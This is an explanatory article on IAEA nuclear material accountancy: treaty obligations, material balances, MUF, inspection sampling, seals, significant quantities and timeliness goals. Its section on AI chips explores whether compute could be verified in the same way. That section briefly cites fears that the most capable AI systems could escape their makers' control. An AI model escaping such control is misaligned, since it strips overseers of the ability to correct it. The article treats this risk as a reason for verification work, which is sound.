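# Nuclear material accountancy under IAEA comprehensive safeguards, and whether AI compute could be accounted for in the same way

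## What safeguards are meant to detect

Nuclear safeguards are the technical measures the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that states do not turn their civil uranium, plutonium or thorium into weapons. The system centres on a set of accounts. Plant operators weigh and analyse the material they hold, governments report the totals, and IAEA inspectors compare the reports with what they find on site. In 2025 the IAEA made nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). In recent years some researchers have asked whether governments could account for the chips used for advanced artificial intelligence in a similar way.

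### Bomb material in the civil fuel cycle

A nuclear explosive works by a chain reaction, in which a neutron splits a heavy nucleus, releasing two or three more neutrons that split further nuclei. In a bomb the reaction has about a microsecond before the heat blows the material apart, so a large share of the neutrons must quickly meet a nucleus that splits readily. Natural uranium won't work because only about 0.7% of it is uranium-235, which a neutron of any speed can split. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which mostly absorbs neutrons or slows them below the energy at which they could split it. A reactor avoids this problem by slowing its neutrons in water or graphite, because slow neutrons are far more likely to split uranium-235, but slowing them takes longer than a bomb has. A bomb therefore needs highly enriched uranium (by convention 20% or more uranium-235, and around 90% in a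 typical weapon) or plutonium, which barely exists in nature but is made in reactors.

Civil nuclear power uses the same elements. Mills concentrate uranium ore, and a conversion plant turns the concentrate into uranium hexafluoride, a compound that becomes a gas when gently heated. An enrichment plant spins the gas in centrifuges until uranium-235 makes up 3 to 5% of the uranium, the level most power reactors use. A fabrication plant presses the enriched uranium into ceramic pellets, loads the pellets into metal rods and bundles the rods into assemblies. Inside the reactor, some of the uranium-238 captures neutrons and becomes plutonium, which makes up roughly 1% of the fuel by the time it is removed. Most countries store this spent fuel. A few reprocess it by dissolving it in acid and chemically separating the plutonium for use in new fuel. Enrichment and reprocessing worry safeguards planners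 most. Centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make weapons-grade uranium, and enriching natural uranium to reactor grade takes well over half of the separation effort needed to reach weapons grade. A reprocessing plant routinely produces separated plutonium.

The IAEA classifies nuclear material by how much processing it needs before it can be used in a weapon. Direct-use material can go into a nuclear explosive without being enriched further or converted into another element in a reactor. It includes highly enriched uranium, uranium-233 (which reactors make from thorium) and plutonium, except plutonium with so much of the isotope plutonium-238 that it generates too much heat. Natural, depleted and low-enriched uranium and thorium are indirect-use material. The plutonium in spent fuel counts as direct-use even though a state would first have to extract it from intensely radioactive waste,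 so the IAEA also distinguishes irradiated from unirradiated material. A state that diverts separated plutonium needs far less time to make a weapon than one that diverts natural uranium, so inspectors have less time to detect the diversion.

The ability to detect missing material depends greatly on its physical form. A power reactor is an item facility, where inspectors can count the fuel because it arrives and leaves in the same sealed assemblies, each with a serial number. Material is hardest to account for in bulk facilities, which include the parts of fabrication plants that handle loose powder, as well as the enrichment and reprocessing plants that carry out the most sensitive steps in the fuel cycle. Material runs through their pipes as powder, liquid or gas, and some of it sticks to the inside. The operator has to weigh, sample and analyse it, and every measurement has an error. If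 a tonne of plutonium in solution is measured to within 1%, 10 kg is in doubt. That is more than the IAEA's "significant quantity" of plutonium, 8 kg, which is the amount with which it cannot exclude the making of a bomb.

### The treaty and the 1972 model agreement

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognises China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States as nuclear-weapon states. All other parties promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons. Article III.1, as summarised in the IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022), commits these other parties to accept IAEA safeguards on all source and special fissionable material in all their peaceful nuclear activities. (Source material is, roughly, natural and depleted uranium and thorium; special fissionable material is plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium.) Under Article III.2, all parties, including the weapon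 states, agree to supply such material, or the specialised equipment for processing it, to non-weapon states only where safeguards will apply. In exchange, Article IV gives the non-weapon states a right to peaceful nuclear energy and a promise of the fullest possible exchange of equipment and know-how. The *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026) gives the number of parties as 191, including North Korea, whose withdrawal in 2003 remains legally contested.

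Safeguards before the treaty were narrower. *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026) reprints the older rules, which covered only material or plants that a state had received through an IAEA project or placed under safeguards by agreement, and any nuclear material those plants produced. If a state used its own resources to build a second reactor next to a safeguarded one, it did not have to tell the IAEA about it. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, still have agreements of this older kind.

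The IAEA drew up a new model agreement for the treaty's members, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known to specialists as INFCIRC/153. An agreement on this model is a comprehensive safeguards agreement. Paragraph 2 gives the IAEA the right and the obligation to ensure that safeguards cover all source and special fissionable material in all peaceful nuclear activities, on the state's territory or under its control anywhere. However, paragraph 33 excludes mining and ore processing, and the full procedures begin only when material is pure enough for fuel fabrication or enrichment. Before that stage, the state reports little to the IAEA beyond certain exports and imports.

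Safeguards apply only to material in peaceful use, so under paragraph 14 a state may take material out of safeguards for a military use that is not an explosive, such as submarine reactors. The state has to agree an arrangement with the IAEA and keep it informed of the total quantity and composition of the material. Safeguards resume when the material returns to peaceful use. Some states now plan naval nuclear propulsion, and the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) mentions their continuing consultations with the IAEA.

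### Detection, deterrence and "purposes unknown"

Paragraph 28 of the IAEA's model agreement defines the objective of safeguards as "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" from peaceful activities to weapons or other explosives, "or for purposes unknown", and deterrence of diversion "by the risk of early detection". Inspectors have no power to stop a shipment or seize material. Safeguards are meant to work by warning other governments while they still have time to act, and by leading a state that is considering diversion to expect that it will be caught. The objective covers only significant quantities of material, but the model agreement gives no figure for "significant" or "timely", and the IAEA had to supply both later.

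The words "purposes unknown" make the IAEA's task much easier. The agency has to show only that declared material has left its peaceful use and that nobody can establish where it went. Without those words, it would have to show that missing plutonium was destined for a bomb, which would mean finding a weapons workshop or proving what a government intended. Paragraph 19 does not even require proof of diversion. The Board of Governors, the group of member states that oversees the IAEA, may report a state to the UN Security Council if it finds that the agency "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion". However, the Board must take account of how much assurance the safeguards have provided and give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it.

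That restraint is sensible, because verification can fail without anyone being deceitful. The European Union noted that in 2025 the IAEA could not check some material that Ukraine had previously declared, because of conditions outside Ukraine's control during Russia's war, and that the agency found no indications of a proliferation concern there.

Paragraph 29 of the IAEA model calls material accountancy a measure "of fundamental importance" and gives containment and surveillance a supporting role. Accountancy establishes how much material there is. Containment and surveillance uses seals, cameras and sensors to show whether anyone has moved or touched the material since the last measurement, so inspectors do not have to measure it all again. One good reason for its supporting role is that a seal can show that a container has stayed shut, but not how much plutonium was inside when somebody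 closed it.

The operator of each plant measures the nuclear material and keeps the records. The state runs a national system of accounting and control and reports to the IAEA. The IAEA then verifies the findings of the state's system. Paragraph 7 of INFCIRC/153 requires this verification to include independent measurements and observations by the IAEA, and paragraph 31 requires the IAEA to make full use of the state's system and avoid unnecessary duplication.

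This saves a great deal of money, but it means that the state under suspicion keeps the accounts. Detecting false records therefore depends on inspectors taking enough measurements of their own, with enough accuracy. The governments that negotiated the model agreement also limited what inspectors can do. The IAEA may request only the minimum information it needs and must avoid undue interference in the running of plants. A state may also object to individual inspectors, although the Board can take up repeated refusals.

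### Declared and undeclared material

An account can help to establish whether the material a state has declared is still there. Measurements at declared plants cannot directly show whether the state also has material, or a whole plant, that it never declared. Specialists call a declaration correct if what it lists is accurate, and complete if it lists everything it should. *Understanding IAEA Safeguards*, a tutorial from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation, describes safeguards as a check on both. Paragraph 2 of the 1972 model supports that reading, since "all" material must include undeclared material. But most of the model's working procedures concern declared material, and for undeclared material the IAEA relies heavily on the Additional Protocol, a later supplementary agreement that widens its access to information and places.

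The difference affects what the IAEA is prepared to certify. Its strongest finding, the "broader conclusion", is that all of a state's nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. According to the European Union, the IAEA drew that conclusion for 75 states in its report on 2025. It was still evaluating whether it could do so for another 63 states, all of which had both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol in force.

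The IAEA now considers both kinds of cheating together when it plans inspections, using a method described in its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Analysts work out the paths by which a particular state could acquire material for a weapon, whether by diverting declared material, misusing a declared plant or running a secret one, and estimate how long each path would take. For secret plants, they use a model facility with standard times for processing one significant quantity. A path of two years or less is "near term", one of two to five years is "medium term", and anything longer is "long term". The IAEA verifies more often and more intensively where a path is short or involves separated plutonium, highly enriched uranium, enrichment or reprocessing. To look for undeclared steps, it combines visits under the Additional Protocol with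 analysis of information at its headquarters. Unlike material accountancy, this search does not give results with a calculable measurement error.

Almost every state now has a safeguards agreement. By the IAEA's count, 191 states had agreements in force on 30 June 2025, and three non-nuclear-weapon members of the treaty still lacked the comprehensive agreement that Article III requires. The European Union noted in June 2026 that two of the three, Guinea and Somalia, had brought theirs into force that year, which appears to leave only Equatorial Guinea. Madden (2026), a safeguards evaluator at the IAEA, writes in *Viewpoint* that the agency implements safeguards in 192 states. By then 193 states should have had agreements. The figures probably differ because of North Korea, which has had an agreement since 1992 but has admitted no inspectors since 2009.

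Some states have a safeguards agreement but no account for the IAEA to check. States with little or no nuclear material can adopt a small quantities protocol, which suspends most of the agreement's procedures, and 99 states had one in operation in mid-2025. Thirteen of those states still used the original version, which doesn't require even an initial report of what a state holds. The IAEA no longer draws any conclusion about those thirteen, because it has no opening balance and no right to inspect, and therefore nothing to compare.

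### Chips and computation

Proposals to account for AI would track chips instead of nuclear material. An AI chip is a processor that performs very large numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel, mostly the matrix arithmetic on which modern AI systems run. Engineers count this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. In a training run, developers pass data through a model and adjust its internal numbers until it performs well, which for the largest models can occupy many thousands of chips for weeks or months. Some researchers and policy specialists fear that the most capable systems could escape their makers' control or give one state a dangerous advantage, and they would like governments to be able to agree limits on the largest training runs. Governments would be unlikely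 to keep to such limits for long without a way to check on their rivals. Chips are easier to track than trained models, which are files that can easily be copied and hidden, because chips are physical objects that only a few factories in the world can make. A given number of chips can also perform only so many operations in a month. An inspector who knew that maximum could ask the owner to explain what the chips had been doing, and see how much computation was left unexplained.

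## How a nuclear material account is kept and checked

The IAEA keeps a running total of the nuclear material in each state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, but most of the checking happens at the level of the material balance area. Each state's nuclear sites consist of one or more of these areas, and each area has its own account. The method resembles a warehouse stocktake, in which staff start from the last count, add what has come in, subtract what has gone out, and compare the result with what is on the shelves.

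### Drawing the boundaries

Under paragraph 110 of the IAEA's model agreement, an area qualifies as a material balance area if the quantity of nuclear material in each transfer into or out of it can be determined, and the physical inventory inside it can be determined when necessary. An area with an unmeasured exit or a tank that nobody could gauge would not qualify. Operators usually propose the boundaries. The IAEA then sets the ones it will use, based on design information that the state must supply before nuclear material reaches a new plant.

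Paragraph 46(b) gives the IAEA four criteria for this choice. The size of an area should depend on how accurately the operator can close the balance there. The boundaries should use containment and surveillance, such as walls, seals and cameras. These make it hard for material to leave unmeasured, so measurement can be concentrated at a few points. The IAEA may merge several areas into one if it can still verify the result. A state may ask for a special area around a commercially sensitive process step, so that inspectors can check what goes in and out without studying the process itself.

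Accuracy is the hardest of these to satisfy. The uncertainty of a balance grows with the amount of material in it, so the same loss is harder to detect in a larger area. But dividing a facility into smaller areas creates more boundaries, and the operator has to measure everything that crosses them. The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) says that most facilities are a single area, but suggests three for a fuel fabrication plant: a store for incoming uranium, a process area, and a store for finished fuel. Much of the uranium is in the two stores, as cylinders or finished assemblies that staff can count. Leaving it out of the process balance makes that balance more sensitive to a loss. The split also separates disagreements with the supplier over a delivery from discrepancies that arise inside the plant. States can also combine very small holdings at many scattered sites,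 such as university laboratories, into one "catch-all" area.

Within each area, the state and the IAEA agree on key measurement points, where the material takes a form that staff can measure. Staff measure flow at points on the boundary, such as a scale for arriving cylinders, and inventory at points in stores. The choice of points also affects where inspectors can go, because on routine inspections paragraph 76 allows them access only to the plant's records and to agreed "strategic points", which include key measurement points and the places where the IAEA uses seals and cameras. Even if the two sides choose these points badly, inspectors have no general right to look around the rest of the plant on a routine visit.

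### Recording what comes and goes

The basic unit of the account is the batch, a portion of material that a single set of measurements describes. It can be one cylinder of uranium hexafluoride or twenty drums of the same powder. For each batch, the operator records the weight of the element and, for enriched uranium, the weight of uranium-235. Weights are in grams for plutonium and enriched uranium, and in kilograms for natural uranium, depleted uranium and thorium. Each of these materials normally has a separate account, although a state and the IAEA may agree on a unified account for all uranium. Each batch also has a name that is unique within the area and a four-character code for its form. In the IAEA's glossary, for example, BQ2F denotes complete, unused fuel assemblies of uranium dioxide.

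An inventory change is any event that raises or lowers the amount of material in the area. Imports and receipts from other areas raise it, while exports, shipments and measured discards lower it. The state does not report moves between rooms within the area. An operator may have to store waste containing material that nobody can recover for now. This "retained waste" comes off the area's inventory but remains under safeguards, so the inventory can fall without any material leaving the site.

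When a delivery arrives, the receiving plant enters the shipper's figure in its books. It may then weigh and analyse the material itself. The shipper/receiver difference is the quantity the shipper stated minus the quantity the receiver measured. If the shipper states 100 kg for a drum and the receiver measures 95 kg, the difference is 5 kg, and the receiver takes 5 kg off its books on the day it establishes the new figure. Small differences are normal because two laboratories with separately calibrated instruments rarely agree exactly, but they should go in both directions. If a plant keeps measuring slightly less than its supplier states, either somebody's instruments are wrong or material is going missing on the way.

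In a reactor, part of the nuclear material turns into other elements. A fuel assembly might enter a power reactor with 500 kg of uranium and come out with about 470 kg of uranium and 5 kg of plutonium. The remaining 25 kg or so has mostly split into lighter elements, which the account does not cover. The operator records the 30 kg decrease in uranium as "nuclear loss" and the 5 kg of plutonium as "nuclear production". The operator calculates both quantities from the energy the reactor has produced and where each assembly sat in the core, because the material is inside sealed, intensely radioactive fuel and is not weighed. The plutonium figure remains an estimate unless a reprocessing plant dissolves the fuel and measures its contents, and most spent fuel is never reprocessed.

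Nuclear loss continues in storage through radioactive decay. Plutonium-241, for example, has a half-life of about 14 years, and its decay reduces a tonne of plutonium freshly separated from power-reactor fuel by roughly 5 kg in the first year. If the operator forgot to record this decay, most of the plutonium needed for a bomb would soon appear to be missing.

All these entries go into a ledger, which starts from the last physical inventory. The running balance is the book inventory, the amount that should be in the area. An auditor should be able to trace each entry to a source document, such as a weighing record, a laboratory result or a delivery note. The model agreement requires the state to have such records kept for at least five years.

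### Taking stock and closing the balance

The book inventory shows only what material should be there, so the operator also takes a physical inventory, typically once a year, to find out what is there. At a bulk plant, staff may stop production and clean out the equipment. They move the material to where they can reach it, group similar containers, weigh and sample anything without an accepted measurement, and put a coloured label on each item so that nobody counts it twice. Some plants only partly clean out their equipment, or keep running and estimate how much material is in the pipes.

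Even a thorough clean-out leaves some material, called hold-up, in pipes, filters and corners of equipment. Operators estimate hold-up mainly with models of the particular equipment, and those estimates are less certain than ordinary measurements. Some hold-up comes out during maintenance, but material that has plated onto the inside of a fixed pipe may stay there until the plant is dismantled.

The operator can then close the balance by calculating the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

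MUF = (opening inventory + increases) − (decreases + closing inventory)

A positive MUF means staff found less material than the books show, and a negative one means they found more. An imaginary plant that makes reactor fuel from uranium enriched to 4% can serve as an example, with the whole plant treated as one area.

| Entry for the year | Uranium (kg) |
|---|---:|
| Opening physical inventory | 60,000 |
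| Increases (receipts) | 400,000 |
| Decreases (shipments and measured waste) | 405,000 |
| Book inventory at the end of the year | 55,000 |
| Closing physical inventory | 54,850 |
| MUF | 150 |

The 150 kg of missing uranium contains 6 kg of uranium-235, less than a tenth of the IAEA's significant quantity for uranium of this kind. It is also less than 0.04% of the uranium the plant received. If the scale for incoming cylinders read too high by that percentage all year, that error alone would explain the discrepancy and no uranium would be missing. The uranium could also be in a filter or in waste drums whose contents were underestimated, or someone could have stolen it. MUF would be 150 kg in every case. The IAEA's handbook says that MUF is not in itself an indication of diversion, but that it estimates how much material might have been available to divert. Whether 150 kg is cause for concern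 depends on how it compares with sigma MUF, the spread expected from measurement error alone. Even a MUF of zero would not rule out a loss, because measurement errors can cancel it out.

At an item facility, MUF should be exactly zero. A reactor operator does not open fuel assemblies to remeasure the uranium at every stocktake. The same figure for each assembly, adjusted for calculated production and loss, appears on both sides of the balance, so measurement error cancels out. Any remainder means a bookkeeping mistake or a missing item. At a bulk facility, staff measure the material when it arrives, measure it again in a different form when it leaves, and estimate how much is still in the equipment. The errors in those figures are partly independent, so a non-zero MUF is normal. Reporting exactly zero every year would raise suspicion that somebody was adjusting the numbers.

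Whether a plant counts as an item facility or a bulk facility depends more on its fuel than on the type of plant. In its 2001 glossary, the IAEA treats Canadian CANDU reactors as item facilities even though they refuel while running, because their fuel comes in distinct bundles. Reactors that burn large numbers of small fuel pebbles count as bulk facilities, because nobody tracks each pebble separately.

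### Reporting to the IAEA

When a safeguards agreement enters into force, the state sends the IAEA an initial report of all the material the agreement covers. After that, it files three kinds of accounting report for each material balance area. An inventory change report lists the batches that have entered, left or changed, and is due within 30 days of the end of the month in which the change happened. A physical inventory listing lists every batch found at a stocktake. A material balance report starts from the opening inventory, adds and subtracts the changes, and gives the difference between the result and the closing inventory, which is the material unaccounted for (MUF). The state sends this report within 30 days of the stocktake, with the listing attached. Twice a year, the IAEA sends the state the book inventory for each area according to the IAEA's own records, so that they can find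 any discrepancies.

These deadlines are slow by modern business standards. A shipment on 1 March need not appear in a report until 30 April. For emergencies, the model agreement requires a state to send a special report without delay if it believes it may have lost more than an agreed amount of material, or if containment has changed so that someone could remove material without authorisation. At some plants the IAEA also uses "mailbox" declarations, in which the operator enters information such as receipts, production and shipments into a secure electronic mailbox, in some cases every day. An inspector who arrives at short notice can then compare the plant with figures that the operator submitted before knowing about the visit.

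### Checking the records

Everything in the account so far has come from the operator. In the fuel plant example, an operator who wanted to report a MUF of zero could declare a closing inventory of 55,000 kg instead of 54,850 kg, and the account would balance.

Inspectors first compare the plant's accounting records with its operating records, the supporting documents, and the state's reports to the IAEA. A false entry will escape notice only if it agrees with records that other people made for other purposes. For example, a reactor's energy output limits how much plutonium its operator can plausibly declare. Inspectors then update the book inventory from the figure they established on their previous visit.

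At headquarters, IAEA staff match each shipment that one area reports with a receipt that another area reports. Every six months they send states the results and ask for further information where they need it. This check uses no instruments, but it makes it harder to hide a loss by inventing a shipment, because somebody else has to invent a receipt. If the supposed customer is abroad, a second government has to join in the deception.

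### Measuring the material

Records alone cannot confirm what is in a drum, so inspectors also verify the physical inventory during the operator's stocktake or soon after it. They count items, read serial numbers and weigh containers. They use two types of method to determine what the containers hold.

Non-destructive assay measures radiation from outside a container. Each radioactive isotope emits gamma rays at characteristic energies, so a detector can identify the isotopes present and estimate how enriched a cylinder of uranium is. Plutonium also emits neutrons spontaneously, often two or more at once from the same nucleus. An instrument that counts neutrons arriving together can separate them from the background and measure how much plutonium is present. Uranium emits too few neutrons for this, so inspectors expose it to a small neutron source and count the neutrons from the resulting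 fissions. In storage ponds, they can look for the faint blue glow that spent fuel produces in water and a dummy assembly does not. A newer instrument images a cross-section of a spent assembly and can detect a single missing rod.

Destructive analysis is generally more accurate but slower. An inspector weighs the container, takes a small sample and sends it to a laboratory, often the IAEA's own at Seibersdorf in Austria. In one common method, chemists dissolve the sample and add a known amount of an isotope that it barely contains. A mass spectrometer then measures the ratio between the added isotope and the original ones, which gives the concentration of uranium or plutonium. Multiplying the concentration by the weight gives the total in the container. Because a few grams have to represent a whole drum, the total can be wrong if the powder is poorly mixed, even when the analysis is precise.

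Inspectors can test the operator's measurements as well as the material. Paragraph 75 of the IAEA's model agreement lets them watch staff take samples, obtain duplicates of those samples, observe the calibration of instruments and have the operator's laboratory analyse standards of known composition. They might discover this way that the scale in the fuel plant reads 0.04% too high, an error they could not find by counting cylinders.

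However, paragraph 80 caps routine inspection at 50 person-days a year for a reactor. For a plant that handles plutonium, the cap is 30 person-days multiplied by the square root of its inventory or annual throughput in kilograms, whichever is larger. This cap is never below 450 person-days. A plant with 900 kg of plutonium can receive up to 900 person-days of inspection a year, and a plant with four times as much can receive only twice as many.

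### Deciding how many items to measure

Since inspectors cannot measure everything, they choose items at random. The IAEA's glossary gives a formula for how many they need:

n = N(1 − b^(1/d))

Here N is the number of similar items in the group, b is the accepted chance of missing the loss, and d is the number of items that together make up one significant quantity. If inspectors measure n of the N items, the chance of missing any one tampered item is about 1 − n/N, and the chance of missing all d of them is about (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to b and solving for n gives the formula.

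Suppose a store holds 200 cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each. A significant quantity is 8 kg, so somebody would have to empty four cans to obtain it. For a 90% chance of detection, b is 0.1 and inspectors need to measure 88 cans. For a 50% chance they need to measure 32, and for a 20% chance only 11. These three probabilities correspond to the IAEA's usual high, medium and low levels of verification. The number of cans rises steeply as detection approaches certainty, and inspectors would have to measure 197 to guarantee finding at least one of the four empty cans.

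A diverter could instead take only part of the plutonium from each can. Taking half from each would mean opening eight cans, and by the same formula inspectors would need 51 measurements for a 90% chance of detection. Taking 5% from each would mean opening 80 cans, and six measurements would be enough. But those six would have to be precise enough to detect 100 g missing from 2 kg, whereas a quick radiation reading can reveal an empty can. The IAEA calls these gross, partial and bias defects, according to how much is missing, and it divides its sample between methods of different precision to cover all three. This lets inspectors make many quick measurements and only a few precise ones.

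The formula assumes that inspectors detect tampering whenever they measure a tampered can. Instruments sometimes miss it, so the true chance of detection can be lower than the nominal 90%. The required sample also grows with the number of cans. With 2,000 cans instead of 200, inspectors would have to measure 876 to have the same chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg.

### Seals and cameras

Seals and cameras reduce that burden by preserving continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where measured material is. Some IAEA seals are single-use devices with a unique number and unique surface markings, which inspectors compare with earlier records. Others contain electronics that monitor a loop of optical fibre and log each time somebody opens it. With both types, inspectors also have to examine the container and the way the seal is attached, because somebody could remove material without breaking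 the seal, for example through a hole in the back of the container.

Cameras cover places where people have to move material, such as a reactor hall. Radiation detectors can also work unattended, for example by counting fuel bundles leaving a reactor that refuels while running. Many other reactors stay closed for as long as 18 months between refuellings. Inspectors who visit in between can rely on the seal over the core and verify the fuel when the operator next opens the reactor.

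When a seal is broken or the video has a gap, the IAEA measures the material again to check whether any is missing. A broken seal or a gap does not prove that anyone took material, and workers sometimes break seals by accident. Remeasuring is easy for a can on a shelf but very hard for spent fuel inside a heavy storage cask. Where measurement is difficult, the IAEA normally uses two containment or surveillance measures together, so that the record stays continuous if one fails.

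### How someone could falsify an account

The IAEA's glossary lists the general methods a state might use to hide a diversion. Each method has a corresponding check, but some checks are stronger than others.

| Method of concealment | Main check |
|---|---|
| Tampering with seals or cameras, or interfering with the accounting | Tamper-indicating equipment, followed by fresh measurements |
| Overstating shipments or waste, understating receipts or production, or giving false operating data | Comparing sets of records, matching transfers and measuring flows |
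| Removing material but still declaring it as present | Measuring a random sample of containers |
| Replacing material with dummies or less valuable material | Radiation measurements and laboratory analysis |
| Borrowing material from another plant during an inspection | Inspecting several plants at once, or at random and at short notice |
| Hiding a loss in shipper/receiver differences | Testing the differences statistically, singly and over time |
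| Hiding a loss in MUF | Testing MUF statistically |
| Obstructing inspectors | Treating the refusal as a possible anomaly, which the Board of Governors can take up |

A state could combine several of these, such as by letting part of a loss appear in MUF and hiding the rest with a false closing inventory. The IAEA therefore also recalculates the balance using its own measurements. If it estimated from its samples that the fuel plant's closing inventory was 54,650 kg, the balance would show 350 kg missing instead of the operator's 150 kg. The IAEA also watches for unusual trends in entries such as waste and nuclear loss, which an operator could adjust to get the MUF they wanted if nobody verified them.

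Most of the methods in the table leave something false for an inspector to find, such as an empty can or a shipment that never arrived, but hiding a loss in MUF does not. The records can be accurate, the seals intact and every container as full as its label indicates, because the operator openly reports the missing material as unaccounted for and relies on everyone attributing it to measurement error. The IAEA acknowledges that its chance of detecting this is low where measurements are poor or a plant handles very large amounts of material.

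## How much material matters, and how quickly its loss must be noticed

The IAEA's figures for how much nuclear material is "significant" and how quickly its loss must be detected to be "timely" date from the late 1970s. These figures affect how many cans inspectors measure in a plutonium store and how soon the inspectors return. Critics have argued for decades that the quantities are too large and the detection times too long. A threshold for AI compute would need equivalents of both figures.

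### Significant quantities

The 2022 edition of the IAEA glossary has the same values as the 2001 edition:

| Material | One significant quantity |
|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Uranium below 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235, or 10 tonnes of natural uranium, or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes |

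For enriched uranium, the figures count only the uranium-235, so the total weight of a significant quantity depends on the enrichment. At 4%, it is 1,875 kg of uranium, or nearly four reactor fuel assemblies of 500 kg each. Once the fuel is spent, two assemblies with 5 kg of plutonium each exceed a significant quantity of plutonium. A state that diverted low-enriched uranium would have to enrich it further, and enrichment leaves some of the uranium-235 in the waste. This helps explain why the value for low-enriched uranium is three times that for highly enriched uranium.

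A significant quantity is an estimate of how much material a state would have to take from its civil stock, including an allowance for losses in processing and manufacturing. It differs from a critical mass, which is the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction and varies with the material's shape, density and surroundings.

Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, warns that people often misread the significant quantity as the minimum needed for a bomb, or as the approximate amount in one. The IAEA defines it as the amount of material from which it cannot rule out that a bomb could be made. Read literally, this implies that the IAEA can rule out a bomb made from much less, which is what the critics dispute.

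### Where the values came from

The IAEA asked its Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, a panel of technical experts, to find numbers. According to Thomas Cochran, a physicist who worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental organisation, the group considered the problem for several years (*Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, 2005). In 1977 it submitted figures for the significant quantity, the detection time, the probability of detecting a diversion and the probability of a false alarm. The group described them as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, and the IAEA accepted them on that basis.

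Declassified American papers suggest that the technical basis for the IAEA's values was weak. In October 1977 the State Department sent a cable to its embassies proposing 8 kg of plutonium or uranium-233, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, 75 kg in low-enriched uranium and 20 tonnes of thorium. It added that 100 kg would be as acceptable as 75 kg. The IAEA uses the proposed values today. Shea and Smith (1978) briefed the heads of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission on the cable in *US Position on IAEA Safeguards Effectiveness Principles*. They wrote that no formal study lay behind its criteria and that nobody had rigorously checked whether the criteria were consistent with one another.

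The cable went out too late for the advisory group's meeting that September, so it may have followed the group's thinking instead of shaping it. At least one value seems to come from an older rule. The cable caps the total weight of low-enriched, natural and depleted uranium at 20 tonnes because a state may exempt that much depleted uranium from safeguards. The model agreement's exemption limits of 10 tonnes for natural uranium and 20 tonnes for thorium also match the significant quantities.

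In 1990 a British minister told Parliament that the IAEA's member states, including the United Kingdom, accepted the agency's definition of a significant quantity (Hansard, 1990).

### From conversion times to inspection dates

To decide how quickly it should notice a loss, the IAEA estimated how long a state would need to turn each kind of material into the metal parts of a weapon. It calls this the conversion time. The last column of the table below gives the timeliness goals from the IAEA's 2001 glossary.

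| Starting material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, highly enriched uranium or uranium-233 as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials as compounds, unirradiated mixtures or scrap | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium below 20%, and thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The estimates assume that the state already has every plant it needs, including any secret ones, has tested its methods on dummy parts made from substitute materials, and has built and tested the rest of the weapon. They leave out the time needed to transport the diverted material and assemble the device.

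The 2001 glossary says that the time to detect a diversion should correspond approximately to the conversion time. The IAEA based its goals on this rule, using the top of the range of conversion times for irradiated fuel and low-enriched uranium, and rounding three weeks up to a month for compounds. Metal has no separate goal because the IAEA uses only three categories of material for this purpose and puts metal with the other unirradiated direct-use material.

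These goals set how often inspectors visit. Inspectors would check a store of separated plutonium every month between its annual stocktakes, a pond of spent fuel every three months, and a store of fresh reactor fuel once a year. The IAEA could allow longer intervals in a state where it had concluded that there was no undeclared material or activity.

### Sudden and gradual diversion

Under the IAEA's traditional Safeguards Criteria, each plant has an inspection goal with two components. The quantity component covers the work inspectors must do to conclude that nobody diverted a significant quantity of nuclear material over an accounting period, and that the plant did not secretly produce or separate direct-use material. The timeliness component covers the regular checks needed to conclude that nobody abruptly diverted a significant quantity during the calendar year.

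An abrupt diversion is the removal of a significant quantity in a single action, such as taking four 2 kg cans of plutonium from a store overnight. In a protracted diversion, the state removes small amounts that add up to a significant quantity over an accounting period. Taking 160 g of plutonium a week, for example, would yield 8 kg in 50 weeks. Interim inspections are suited to detecting abrupt diversion, because four missing cans leave a gap on a shelf or a broken seal. At a bulk plant, 160 g might be less than the error in a week's measurements, so the IAEA relies mainly on the annual material balance to detect the loss.

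A state could stay below the threshold by spreading a diversion over time or between plants. If it took 4 kg of plutonium a year from one plant, it would have a significant quantity after two years, but the amount taken in each accounting period would be below the threshold. It could also take 1 kg from each of eight plants in the same year. To address diversion from several plants, the 1977 cable applied the 8 kg limit to the state as a whole. Commission staff replied that this would be difficult to achieve in a country with a large nuclear industry. They also warned that governments might take the goal quantities to mean that smaller thefts did not matter. The Safeguards Criteria later included some checks coordinated across a state. These reduce the risk from several small diversions but don't make the plants' measurements more precise.

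In practice the IAEA has given more weight to the quantity component than to timeliness when judging its own performance, according to Heinonen (2017), a former head of the agency's safeguards department. In his analysis for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, he writes that the IAEA still sets minimum quantity and timeliness goals in states with a broader conclusion. However, the agency's annual safeguards report no longer shows whether inspectors met them (FDD, 2017).

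### Targets for a whole state

The IAEA applied the same timeliness goals to all states except those where it had found no sign of undeclared activity. Under the Safeguards Criteria, it assumed that any state might be able to turn diverted material into weapon parts. After inspectors found undeclared programmes in the 1990s, the IAEA began to plan for each state as a whole. Since 2014, it has based every new state-level plan on the ways that state could acquire bomb material.

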